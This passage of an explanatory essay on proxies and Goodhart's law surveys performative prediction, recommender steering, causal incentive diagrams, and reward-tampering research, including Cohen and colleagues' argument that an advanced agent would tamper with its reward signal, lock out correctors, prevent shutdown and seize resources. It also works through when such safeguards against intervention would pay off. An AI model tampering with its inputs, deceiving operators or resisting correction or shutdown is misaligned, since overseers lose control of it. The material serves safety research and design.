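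Officials there wanted a steady income from timber and couldn't measure every tree. Foresters sorted trees into size classes, counted them on sample plots, and used tables for a standard tree to convert the counts into a volume of wood. The tables fitted old mixed forests badly. Over the following decades, foresters replaced such forests with trees of a single species, often Norway spruce, all the same age and planted in rows. They also cleared the undergrowth. A few counts could then represent a whole stand.

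The first generation of spruce grew very well. The damage took about a century to become clear because trees grow so slowly. Scott quotes a forester's estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first trees had lived off soil built up by the old forest, and the foresters had disrupted the supply of nutrients by clearing dead wood and undergrowth. Storms and insects also did more damage where every tree was alike. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and brought in ants and spiders to replace some of what the forest had lost.

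The officials wanted lasting revenue and used the tables as a guide to it. They still remade the forest in a way that suited the tables, and for a few decades both the measure and the revenue improved. However, spruce also grew fast and sold well, which would have been reason enough to plant it, so the case doesn't isolate the value of easier measurement. Scott offers it partly as a metaphor and says that foresters never fully achieved the uniform forest they had in mind. Reading the case as an instance of Goodhart's law is an inference.

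The foresters wrongly treated everything missing from the tables as irrelevant. The tables recorded timber but not soil, so the foresters stabilised the timber and damaged the soil it depended on.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecaster can change the world just by publishing a forecast. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would cause activity that made it wrong. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, and both lie in a bounded range, at least one forecast would come true if published.

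Suppose that 50 people go to a village fête whatever the forecast, and that one more goes for every two people in the forecast, because some people like a crowd. A forecast of 60 brings 80 people. If the forecaster then predicts 80, attendance is 90, and if she predicts 90, attendance is 95. Her forecasts approach 100, and a forecast of 100 would be correct.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in their own *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. Normally a designer chooses a model's parameters, θ, to minimise its average loss (a measure of error) on data from a fixed source. In performative prediction the data depend on which model the designer deploys. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys the model θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on those data:

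$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Here z is a data point and ℓ is the loss. The parameters appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this to separate two ways of predicting well. Let φ be the model now in use, and write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the loss of a new model θ on today's data. Then:

$$PR(\theta) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}$$

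A model can lower the first term by fitting the current data better, and the second by shifting the data towards cases that are easier to predict.

A video platform might predict how long people will watch each evening. They watch for 50 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so the best single forecast is 50 and its mean squared error is 400. A new model also forecasts 50 but recommends long serials. People still watch for 50 minutes on average, but the standard deviation falls to 10 and the mean squared error to 100. In the formula, that is 400 + (100 − 400) = 100. All of the improvement came from steering, since the forecast did not change.

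#### How much a firm can gain by steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, suggest how a real platform might do this. It could reward people who make consistent videos, so that the popularity of each new video is easier to predict. They define a firm's performative power, P, as the largest average change in participants' data that any of its available actions can cause. They then prove a limit on what steering can achieve:

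$$PR(\theta_{SL}) \le PR(\theta_{PO}) + 4 L_z P$$

Here θ_SL is the best model for existing data, θ_PO is the best model once its own influence on the data is counted, and L_z is how fast the loss can change as the data change. If P is zero, the firm gains nothing by steering and may as well just learn from existing data. Power depends on the market. In a simple model with two competing firms that offer equivalent services, each firm's power falls to zero, whereas a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power.

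This is the clearest formal support for the view, because it shows how making the world more predictable can bring a benefit and who can obtain it. One limitation is that Hardt and colleagues take predictive accuracy as the firm's objective, although they note that the distinction between learning and steering applies to other objectives too. A firm that used predictions to increase revenue would not steer people towards predictable habits that earned it less.

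Some school districts in the United States, for example, predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the districts intend their predictions to change outcomes in this way. When the help works, the prediction that the student would fail turns out to be wrong. A district that cared only about accuracy would do better to withhold the help. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) draws the same distinction between needing accuracy and wanting to influence the outcome, and gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it. An agent that wants V may therefore have reason to destroy the regularity that its proxy relies on.

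#### The link to Goodhart's law

Kehrenberg and colleagues explicitly connect performative prediction to Goodhart's law. When borrowers change their payment patterns to get a better score from a credit model, or a family buys books because a model uses the number of books at home, a measure has become a target. They add that performative prediction is broader than Goodhart's law because it can happen without anyone manipulating anything. For example, a navigation system may send so many drivers down a quiet road that traffic there becomes slow.

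Maier, Maier and David (2025) also discuss both subjects in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that strongly optimising imperfect objectives leads to a loss of control. They count performativity as a further source of error but leave it out of their main argument because they consider the research too preliminary. Neither work claims that an agent with a useful proxy will try to keep the world stable. That conclusion needs the extra premise that the agent can influence the conditions and gains more than it loses by doing so.

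### Experiments on changing the data

Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning systems would learn to steer their surroundings without anyone intending them to. They distinguish several senses in which a system can have an incentive. An incentive for a behaviour is present if that behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the training method would not lead the system to learn the behaviour, even with ample capacity and experience. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

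The first test is a prediction problem with two random numbers that each average zero. The penalty is the squared error, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty now and removes the first number's whole variance from the expected penalty at the next step.

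Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a program a little after each error, almost never led the program to use this trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, this often produced learners that used the trick. The penalty was unchanged, but the copying favoured learners whose earlier predictions had made their later task easier.

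In the second test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward now but raises its reward at the next step by a larger amount, and the designers set it to consider only the immediate reward. Even without population-based training, agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. They had learned a correlation between their present and previous moves. So designers can't be sure that a short-sighted objective will hide an incentive to change the future.

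Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article increased that user's interest in similar ones, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked what they saw. Over 20 trials, recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner than those trained without it, and they changed the user base faster and users' interests more. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Less accurate ones caused less change with population-based training than without it.

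One remedy was to move learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had made. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender.

Krueger and colleagues call this a specification problem, because the designer wanted accuracy through better predictions but asked only for accuracy. That fits Goodhart's law well, although the link is an inference. The recommender was also optimising accuracy itself, so the experiment shows what a system does when its training selects for a high score. It doesn't show that an agent that wanted well-informed readers would do the same.

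#### Agents that avoid surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, went further and made predictability the reward. SMiRL stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a running estimate, p, of how likely each state is, based on what it has seen so far in the episode. Its reward for reaching a state s is:

$$r = \log p(s)$$

The agent therefore gets more reward in familiar states than in unusual ones. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot outdoors in changing weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through unfamiliar states at first, but afterwards almost nothing surprises it.

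In Tetris, where blocks keep falling whatever the player does, the agent learned to clear rows and eventually stopped losing. It did about as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. In simulated robot tasks, it braced itself at the edge of a cliff and kept its balance on a pedestal while objects hit it. In a maze, when given an added bonus for exploring, it accepted more surprise early on to find a room that its pursuers couldn't enter.

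These results depend on the environment. Berseth and colleagues chose settings where disruptions happen even if the agent does nothing. They expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, where little happens unless the player acts. In environments like that, an agent optimising for predictability can achieve it by doing almost nothing.

*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied surprise minimization to simulated energy pricing. The agent received its ordinary reward for managing energy demand plus a reward for minimizing surprise, weighted at about 0.12. Energy use became steadier than under the ordinary reward alone, and the agent settled on a policy that made its environment more stable.

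In all of these experiments, the agent received a reward for predictability itself. The experiments show that an agent with that goal will learn to control its surroundings when they are unpredictable. They don't test whether an agent that merely uses a proxy would acquire a similar goal.

### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised the claim that a system rewarded for clicks will learn to change its users so that they are easier to predict. The simulated recommender's behaviour is consistent with this claim, but its designers built in the rule that seeing an article increases interest in the topic. Its simulated users also had no friends or other sources of news, and they could not become bored.

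Evidence from real platforms bears on the weaker claim that platforms can shift people's behaviour. Hardt and colleagues propose to measure a platform's power by what happens when it swaps the first two items on a page. Other researchers had already estimated how much an advertisement's position affects clicks, and such estimates give a lower limit on how far the platform can shift behaviour. They don't show whether people's later behaviour became easier to predict, or whether a system changed it to make it more predictable.

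Testing the stronger claim would require comparing similar groups of real users under two recommenders, only one of which could benefit from its own influence, and measuring how well an independent model predicted each group. Neither the simulation nor the work on performative power did this. The claim remains a plausible hypothesis about real users, though its mechanism has been demonstrated in a toy world.

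The opposite effect is also possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that recommendations can fulfil themselves because people watch what a site displays, whereas traffic forecasts can defeat themselves because drivers all move to the road predicted to be empty.

### What control has to compete with

An agent whose proxy has become unreliable can control the conditions, measure better, recalibrate, or restrain itself. The proxy gives it reason to choose control only where control takes less effort or works better than the other three options.

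Better measurement is often the easiest alternative to controlling the surroundings. A light sensor would let the greenhouse agent correct for clouds without closing the blinds, which in Ashby's terms increases the variety of its responses. Averaging several photographs can take the place of steadier lamps. More measurement doesn't help if the agent doesn't know which disturbance to measure.

Recalibration means relearning the link between U and V. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026), a speculative paper on agency, describes the choice in general terms, saying that a surprised agent can change its model to fit the world or change the world to fit its model. In the greenhouse, the agent could ask the gardener to inspect the roots of five plants a week and compare the results with the plants' scores. This takes little effort if a few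 observations of V are enough, but it is impossible if there are none.

Recalibration can still work when an agent's own predictions shift the data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the loss, repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data don't respond too strongly to the predictions. At the fête, each round of retraining halved the remaining error. If every person in the forecast had instead brought 1.2 more people, the forecasts would have grown without limit.

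A stable model is the best available for the data it produces, but another model might produce data on which it achieves a lower loss. Suppose θ is a number between −1 and 1, the loss is θ²/2 − zθ, and the data respond so that z = 0.75θ. Retraining sets the new θ equal to the last z, so θ shrinks by a quarter each time and approaches zero. But the loss after deployment is −θ²/4, which is highest at zero, so retraining leads to the worst model in the range. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) identifies this possibility and argues that in such settings designers have to look beyond stability. An agent that took its own influence into account would steer towards −1 or 1, so here the failure of recalibration does favour control.

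Accuracy alone also can't show which remedy a system has used. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that shape the data and whose predictions no feasible computation could distinguish from the true outcomes. The owner of such a system could check its forecasts carefully and find them excellent without noticing its effect on people.

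Restraint, such as stopping early or leaving difficult cases to the gardener, protects even against disturbances that the agent hasn't thought of. But the agent gives up whatever it would have gained by selecting harder while the proxy was still reliable.

Control is most worthwhile in small, enclosed places with few disturbances, where V is hard to observe and mistakes have serious consequences. This is why laboratories regulate their temperature but farmers don't regulate the weather. Greater capability would make control easier, but it would also help the agent build sensors and learn corrections, so it wouldn't necessarily make the agent favour control.

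An agent that wants healthy plants gains from keeping the light steady but loses if the seedlings are identical, so it must also be careful about which variation it removes. Halving the noise alone raised the expected health of the best of 100 plants from 1.77 to 2.24. If the same intervention also halves the natural variation in health, the figure drops to 0.89, because the plants are too similar for selection to achieve much.

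The view faces a further difficulty when the conditions to be kept stable are people's preferences. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. A recommender that kept its readers' opinions fixed so that its model stayed accurate would control those readers just as much as one that changed their opinions.

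### When stabilising breaks the link

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that regularities in past data are a poor basis for predicting the effects of a new policy. People's behaviour depends partly on the policy in force, so when the policy changes, their behaviour changes too, and the old regularities may disappear. A standard illustration is Fort Knox, where the United States stores gold. Nobody has ever robbed it, so the records show no connection between spending on guards and the number of robberies. If the government dismissed the guards on that basis, robberies would soon follow.

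The Lucas critique applies to attempts to preserve a regularity as well as to attempts to exploit it, because both are new policies. Suppose a lender finds that steady monthly payments indicate a reliable borrower, and requires every borrower to pay automatically on the first of the month so that the records stay comparable. Payments become perfectly steady, but the lender can no longer use them to tell who is reliable, because borrowers who would have paid late now look the same as those who would have paid on time.

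The greenhouse agent can make a similar mistake, even though plants don't form expectations about policy. It closes the blinds and vents to keep the light and air constant. Green seedlings used to survive when the gardener moved them outdoors, because sun and wind had already toughened them. The sheltered seedlings are just as green but die in their first cold week outdoors. The agent kept the score steady but removed one of the reasons it had predicted survival.

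Stabilising is safer when it acts only on disturbances that enter after health has affected the leaves. A hood that keeps stray light off the camera meets this condition, but steady lamps above the plants also affect the light the plants live on. To tell the difference, the agent needs to know how the plants, the light and the score affect one another. If it knew enough about this, it could often correct the score for changing conditions instead of stabilising them.

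## The view that a rewarded measure gives reason to take over the measuring

An agent that keeps its lamps steady so that the score stays informative does so because it wants healthy plants and needs the score to find them. If an agent instead wants a high score for its own sake, it gains whenever the recorded number rises, whether or not the score tracks anything. Any part of the process that produces the number may therefore be worth controlling.

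The article *Environmental goals* gives an example of this problem. Designers want an apricot on a plate and train an agent with a signal from a sensor, which is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate and 0 when there isn't. While putting an apricot there is the agent's only effective way to get a 1, learning to get a 1 is the same as learning to put an apricot on the plate. A more capable agent would have other ways, such as holding a photograph of an apricot in front of the sensor.

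### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a chart of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its utility (whatever it is trying to maximise) and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one item to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision comes from something the agent knows when it decides.

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe a program that recommends how much a person should eat. Its utility is the person's fitness. The right amount depends on physical activity, which the program can't observe, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. The step count affects fitness only through the program's recommendation, so the program could gain from a more accurate tracker but not simply from a higher count.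 If its utility were the step count, it would gain from anything that raised the count, including the user shaking the tracker by hand.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general test. A diagram admits a control incentive over X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision D through X to the utility U:

$$D \;\dashrightarrow\; X \;\dashrightarrow\; U$$

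Each dashed arrow stands for a chain of solid ones. If such a path exists, the agent has a control incentive over X for at least some strengths of the effects, and otherwise it has none at any strength.

An agent has no control incentive over something its decisions can't affect, even if controlling it would benefit the agent. The greenhouse agent, for example, would benefit from setting the weather but has no way to do so.

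The formal definition compares two expected utilities. There is a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy π*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o]$$

Here, o is what the agent has observed, d is an alternative decision, and U with the subscript is the utility that would result if only X behaved as it would under d. Suppose the green filter raises the greenhouse score from 70 to 98. An agent that maximises the score fits the filter and gets 98. If it had fitted the filter but the picture had looked as it would without one, the score would have been 70. The two values differ, so the agent has a control incentive over the picture.

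#### The camera and the gardener

Two of the paths in the greenhouse are:

$$D \to \text{filter} \to \text{picture} \to U$$

$$D \to \text{door lock} \to \text{gardener's visit} \to \text{tomorrow's picture} \to \text{tomorrow's } U$$

In the diagram, an agent that wants a high score can have a control incentive over both the picture and the gardener's visit, because the gardener may remove the filter or change the agent's settings.

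For an agent that wants healthy plants, the utility is V, and the picture affects V only through what the agent does after seeing it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that the only reason such an agent has to influence an observation is to make it more informative about something else. The agent therefore has a reason to clean the lens but not to fit the filter. The gardener also prunes the plants, so her visits affect V directly. The diagram therefore admits a control incentive over her access even for this agent, which might want to let a careful gardener in or keep a careless one out.

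A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If the gardener never looked at the camera or the settings, the agent might gain nothing by locking her out, although the diagram might still include the path. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives, that whoever draws the diagram must know what affects what, and that it is hard to represent causal relationships that change over time in a diagram.

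#### Telling a purpose from a side effect

Every good plan an agent has may affect something that the agent has no reason to affect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates purposes from side effects, and proves that the path criterion for intention is the same as the one for control incentives. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

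In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

A similar test could help with the locked greenhouse door. The owner could cancel the gardener's visits for a week. An agent that locks the door to keep the heat in would still lock it, but one that locks it to keep the gardener out would have no reason to. If the agent stops locking the door, the owner could bring the gardener back but move the seedlings out of her reach. The agent would then leave the door open if it had been protecting the seedlings, and lock it if it had been protecting the filter.

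This way of inferring intentions from behaviour works only if the agent responds optimally to each change. The result would be misleading if the agent locked the door out of habit, or if it worked out why the owner had moved the seedlings.

### A recommender with and without the incentive

Everitt and colleagues apply their criterion to a program that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the diagram admits a control incentive over opinions. For example, the program might get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict.

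They then reward the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions has no effect on this prediction, so there is no longer a path to the reward through opinions. The path through predicted clicks still gives the program a reason to find posts that the user would like.

This works only if the prediction is about the original user. If the model has learned from clicks that people made after earlier posts influenced them, its predictions may include the effect of that influence. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the program offered that post individually. Even then, the posts can change people's opinions. The redesign removes a reason for the program to change them, but it doesn't give the program a reason to avoid doing so.

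The strength of an incentive to manipulate the user also depends on the alternatives. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches anything that is addictive or matches that preference. A recommender that knows the preference does equally well by satisfying it or by showing addictive content. A recommender that couldn't observe the preference would succeed half the time by guessing and every time by showing addictive content. Better information about the user would therefore remove the advantage of manipulation in this example.

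### Tampering with the program or its input

The reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with this program from tampering with the information it receives. In the greenhouse, rewriting the greenness program or preventing the gardener from correcting it would be tampering with the reward function. Using the filter is input tampering, because the program works as designed but receives a misleading picture.

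They don't count it as tampering when an agent exploits a badly chosen reward function without interfering with it, for example by letting algae cover the benches to raise its score.

They also give some precedents for tampering with the reward function. In some versions of Super Mario, a particular sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use this to set its own score. In experiments reported in 1954, rats could press a button to activate an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre, and they became so addicted to pressing it that they forgot to eat and sleep.

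The diagrams show when tampering could benefit an agent, but not whether the agent would discover this.

### Does the reward follow the world or the signal?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably discover that it has reason to take over the measuring. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

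To set aside the difficulty of measuring what people want, suppose designers have a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the number, and a computer reads it and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The distal model is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model is that it equals the number the camera records. The two numbers have always been the same, so past rewards fit both models equally well.

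#### Why the agent would run a test

The first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person. Cohen imagines an agent that plays each of a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game working out what earns points.

The second is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty. It will test a hypothesis if it expects to gain more from the answer than it loses by running the test.

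Third, the agent must not start with a strong bias against the proximal model. Cohen thinks this assumption would fail for a program that plays only chess, because "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chessboard. But an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work can represent the proximal model with little added complexity.

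The fourth assumption is that the agent loses little by running the test. The agent could hold a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. If the reward matches the paper, the distal model is wrong.

To illustrate these assumptions with numbers, suppose the greenhouse agent's reward runs from 0 to 1 an hour. It gets 0.7 by tending the plants, and would get 1 by using the filter if the reward follows the picture. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the reward follows the picture, and it would give up 0.7 in reward to try the filter. The expected benefit of the test is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for every hour that remains, so the test is worthwhile if the agent has more than about 23 hours left. If the agent thought the chance was one in a million, it would need about 2.3 million hours, or 266 years.

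In the magic-box example, the test favours the proximal model. Cohen and colleagues make the stronger general claim that their idealised agent can never separate the message from what it refers to. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers, and no observation can refute that.

#### Why protecting the signal could take ever more resources

The argument needs two more assumptions to get from tampering to taking control of much else. One is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions probably has some way to gain lasting control over its reward. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest it could win.

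Once the agent has the maximum reward, it can still increase the probability of keeping it. In Hear This Idea, Cohen considers an agent that could reduce its chance of losing the maximum reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. If it cares only about reward, it will do so. Holding up a piece of paper isn't enough, because people would switch the agent off, and even if they couldn't, a comet might hit the equipment.

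People want to use some of the available energy to grow food, but the agent would rather use it to protect its reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion as an advanced agent outcompeting people for natural resources such as energy.

### Disputes over the assumptions

One objection is that an agent trained by reward need not want reward. The interviewers raise it by citing *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner. One interviewer compares training to breeding dogs. A breeder picks the best-performing dog in a litter to breed from, but none of the dogs learns about the selection or tries to influence it. Training may likewise favour agents that earn a lot of reward without making reward their goal.

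Cohen replies that an agent that keeps meeting new games must treat the score as evidence of what it should do, which amounts to trying to maximise the score. He also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to get reward. He accepts that a narrowly trained agent might just want to win at chess. In his terms, training has given such an agent a large bias towards the distal model.

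This reply makes it plausible that a versatile agent would investigate where its reward comes from, but it doesn't establish what the agent would do with the answer. Cohen's argument assumes that the hypothesis that best predicts the reward is also the best account of the goal, so the paper test changes what the agent pursues. An agent with another idea of V, perhaps from what people had told it, could learn from the same test that the camera is easy to fool. It would then have reason to protect the camera or stop relying on it. The argument therefore applies to an agent that has the proxy as its goal, or learns its goal only from the signal. Whether training produces such agents is an empirical question.

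Another interviewer suggests that designers could cover the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replies that they would need some way to tell it, such as a button. The proximal model could then become "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which also fits the evidence. He thinks repeated moves like this might make the proximal model complicated enough for the agent to ignore, and he would like people to find out whether they do.

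The interviewers also ask why the agent wouldn't just edit the number in its own memory, which looks much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answers that the edit would secure the reward only until someone noticed and shut the agent down. An agent that cares about the long run therefore needs to prevent people from shutting it down, whichever part of the measuring process it tampers with.

Other AI systems might stop an agent from taking over the measuring, but Cohen expects that the most advanced agent could offer to secure their rewards as well, and that they would have no reason to refuse. This assumes that the other systems also want reward above all. If some of them aimed for healthy plants or honest measurement instead, the offer might not interest them.

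Cohen also doubts that a weaker agent would attempt a smaller version of the takeover. Such an agent would expect people to shut it down, so misbehaving would be a poor way to get long-term reward. Good behaviour from weak agents is therefore little evidence of how strong ones would behave, which makes his prediction difficult to test early.

One of the interviewers asks how much of the danger comes from the confusion between the box and the camera. Cohen concedes that an agent convinced of the distal model might also seek power, to make sure that everything goes well. He regards that as good behaviour because, by assumption, the number on the box tracks how good the world is. The proxy therefore affects what the agent would use its power for, but an agent with the correct goal could also have a reason to seek power.

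### How far ahead the agent looks

The reason to prevent intervention depends heavily on how long the agent expects to collect its reward. Suppose it scores 1 in each period until someone intervenes, after which it scores nothing. If q is the chance of intervention at the start of each period, the expected total over T periods is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-q)^t = \frac{1-q}{q}\left[1-(1-q)^T\right]$$

| Chance of intervention per period | Expected total over 10 periods | Over 100 periods | Over 1,000 periods |
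|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 62.8 | 99.0 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 95.1 | 631.7 |
| 0.01% | 10.0 | 99.5 | 951.6 |
| 0.001% | 10.0 | 99.9 | 995.0 |

Now suppose a safeguard takes 1 off the agent's total but reduces the chance of intervention from 1% to 0.1%. Before subtracting that 1, the safeguard raises the expected total by about 32 over 100 periods, but by only about 0.5 over 10. The agent gains overall if there are at least 15 periods.

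A second safeguard, which reduces the chance to 0.01%, adds another 4.4 over 100 periods and is worth adding. A third adds only about 0.4 over the same horizon and is not worth adding, but over 1,000 periods it adds about 43. A longer horizon makes more safeguards worthwhile. If the horizon is fixed and the agent gives up the same amount for each one, it eventually stops adding them.

Cohen's claim that an agent would seek ever more resources holds only if taking them doesn't reduce its reward or if its horizon has no practical limit. He points out that people feel that using energy is wasteful, but an agent that only maximises reward does not. That is correct unless the designers made the reward penalise energy use. Such a penalty gives the agent a reason to economise, at least until it can tamper with the penalty as well.

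An attempt to prevent intervention can also provoke it. Ignoring what the agent gives up for the safeguard, an agent with 100 periods ahead would accept up to a 34% risk that the attempt gets it shut down immediately. At that risk, the 95.1 it expects with the safeguard falls to about 62.8 (95.1 × 0.66), which is what it expects without one. With 10 periods ahead, it would accept only about a 5% risk. An owner who watches closely can therefore deter a short-horizon agent much more easily than a long-horizon one.

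The calculation is the same whatever the score measures. An agent that earned 1 for every period of healthy plants would have the same reason to prevent an intervention that ended those periods.

### Designs that remove the path or the motive

Designers can try to change what the agent gains from tampering instead of making tampering physically difficult. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to do this, including giving the agent a short horizon, having it imitate people and limiting how hard it optimises, and they raise concerns about each.

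#### Judging the future by the present reward function

An ordinary reinforcement learner values a plan by the reward the learner will receive, even if the program that computes the reward has changed by then. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an alternative called current reward function optimisation, in which the agent judges possible futures by the reward function it has now.

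Everitt and colleagues use a small grid containing three rocks and one diamond as their running example. At each step, the reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Moving only the diamond to the goal area earns 1 per step. If the agent could rewrite the reward function so that rocks counted as positive, it could earn 3 per step by moving only the rocks, so an ordinary learner would gain from the rewrite. An agent that evaluates futures with its current reward function would value that one at −3 per step and leave the function alone.

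This removes the agent's reason to rewrite the function to get more reward, but the agent still has a reason to feed it misleading input. If the function takes a picture as input, a green filter still produces a high value by the agent's current standard. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as a separate problem and propose other design principles for it. They say the two sets of principles together can prevent both kinds of tampering.

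An agent can avoid input tampering by valuing the state of the plants that it infers from all its evidence, rather than the picture. That requires a good model of how the plants, the camera and the filter work. Cohen points out in Hear This Idea that nobody can give an agent a program for the real world in the way that designers can give it the rules of chess.

The agent may also have a new reason to resist correction. Suppose the owner realises that she wanted the rocks and comes to change the function. The agent expects that, after the change, it would do things its current function counts as harmful, so it has reason to stop her. It would lose that reason if it planned as though its function would never change. But then it would also have no reason to keep the function correctable, and it might block a correction by accident.

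#### Leaving a path out of the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a way to remove an agent's incentive to control a "delicate state", a part of the world that designers don't want the agent to use as a means to its goal. The agent gets credit only for the effects its actions have through approved causal paths.

Let a be an action the agent is considering, ā a default action, and Z(a) the delicate state that results from a. An ordinary objective and a path-specific one are then:

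$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z(a))] \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific: } \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z(\bar{a}))]$$

The path-specific objective evaluates the action as though the delicate state had developed under the default. Suppose the delicate state is the gardener's access, and the default is to leave the door unlocked. The filter is already on the camera, and the gardener will remove it tomorrow unless the agent locks her out. In the ordinary calculation, locking the door raises tomorrow's score from 70 to 98. In the path-specific calculation, she still comes in and removes the filter, so the score stays at 70 and the agent gains nothing by locking the door.

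The agent still gains from the filter until she arrives, unless the designers also exclude the path through the filter from the objective. They therefore have to identify in advance which paths matter. They also need an acceptable default and a causal model accurate enough to simulate what would have happened under it.

Path-specific objectives also don't prevent side effects. They remove the agent's reason to influence the gardener's access for the sake of its score, but don't give it a reason to preserve that access. If locking the door keeps the heat in and helps the plants, the agent may lock it for that reason and shut her out.

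#### A short horizon in a sealed room

A short horizon makes both experiments and safeguards less worthwhile. Boxed Myopic AI, the design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), combines a short horizon with physical isolation. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer and gives it rewards. The agent tries to maximise only the total reward for the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends.

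The agent's output can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when there is no more reward to gain in that episode. The agent therefore cannot use the outside world to increase the reward it optimises, so acquiring money or computers there would not help it.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, show that the agent learns to gain reward at least as well as a human mentor while relying on the mentor less and less. Formally, for any chosen margin, the agent's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. Under a further assumption, which they examine empirically, the agent eventually learns that intervening outside has no effect on its reward.

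The word "eventually" allows for mistakes early on, when the agent may still have a false model in which the outside world matters. The theory behind the design also starts from idealised agents that no computer could run, although Cohen and colleagues think practical approximations are probably possible.

The agent may still gain by flattering, deceiving or threatening the operator within the episode, because the operator gives the rewards. The operator's actions after leaving can also have large effects outside, even though the agent had no reason to aim for those effects.

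Designers also have to make sure that training doesn't bring the long horizon back. Some agents that Krueger and colleagues trained to consider only immediate reward still learned to give up immediate reward for more at the next step. An agent that did have a short horizon would be less useful for work that takes months, such as raising a crop from seed.

#### Uncertainty about the objective

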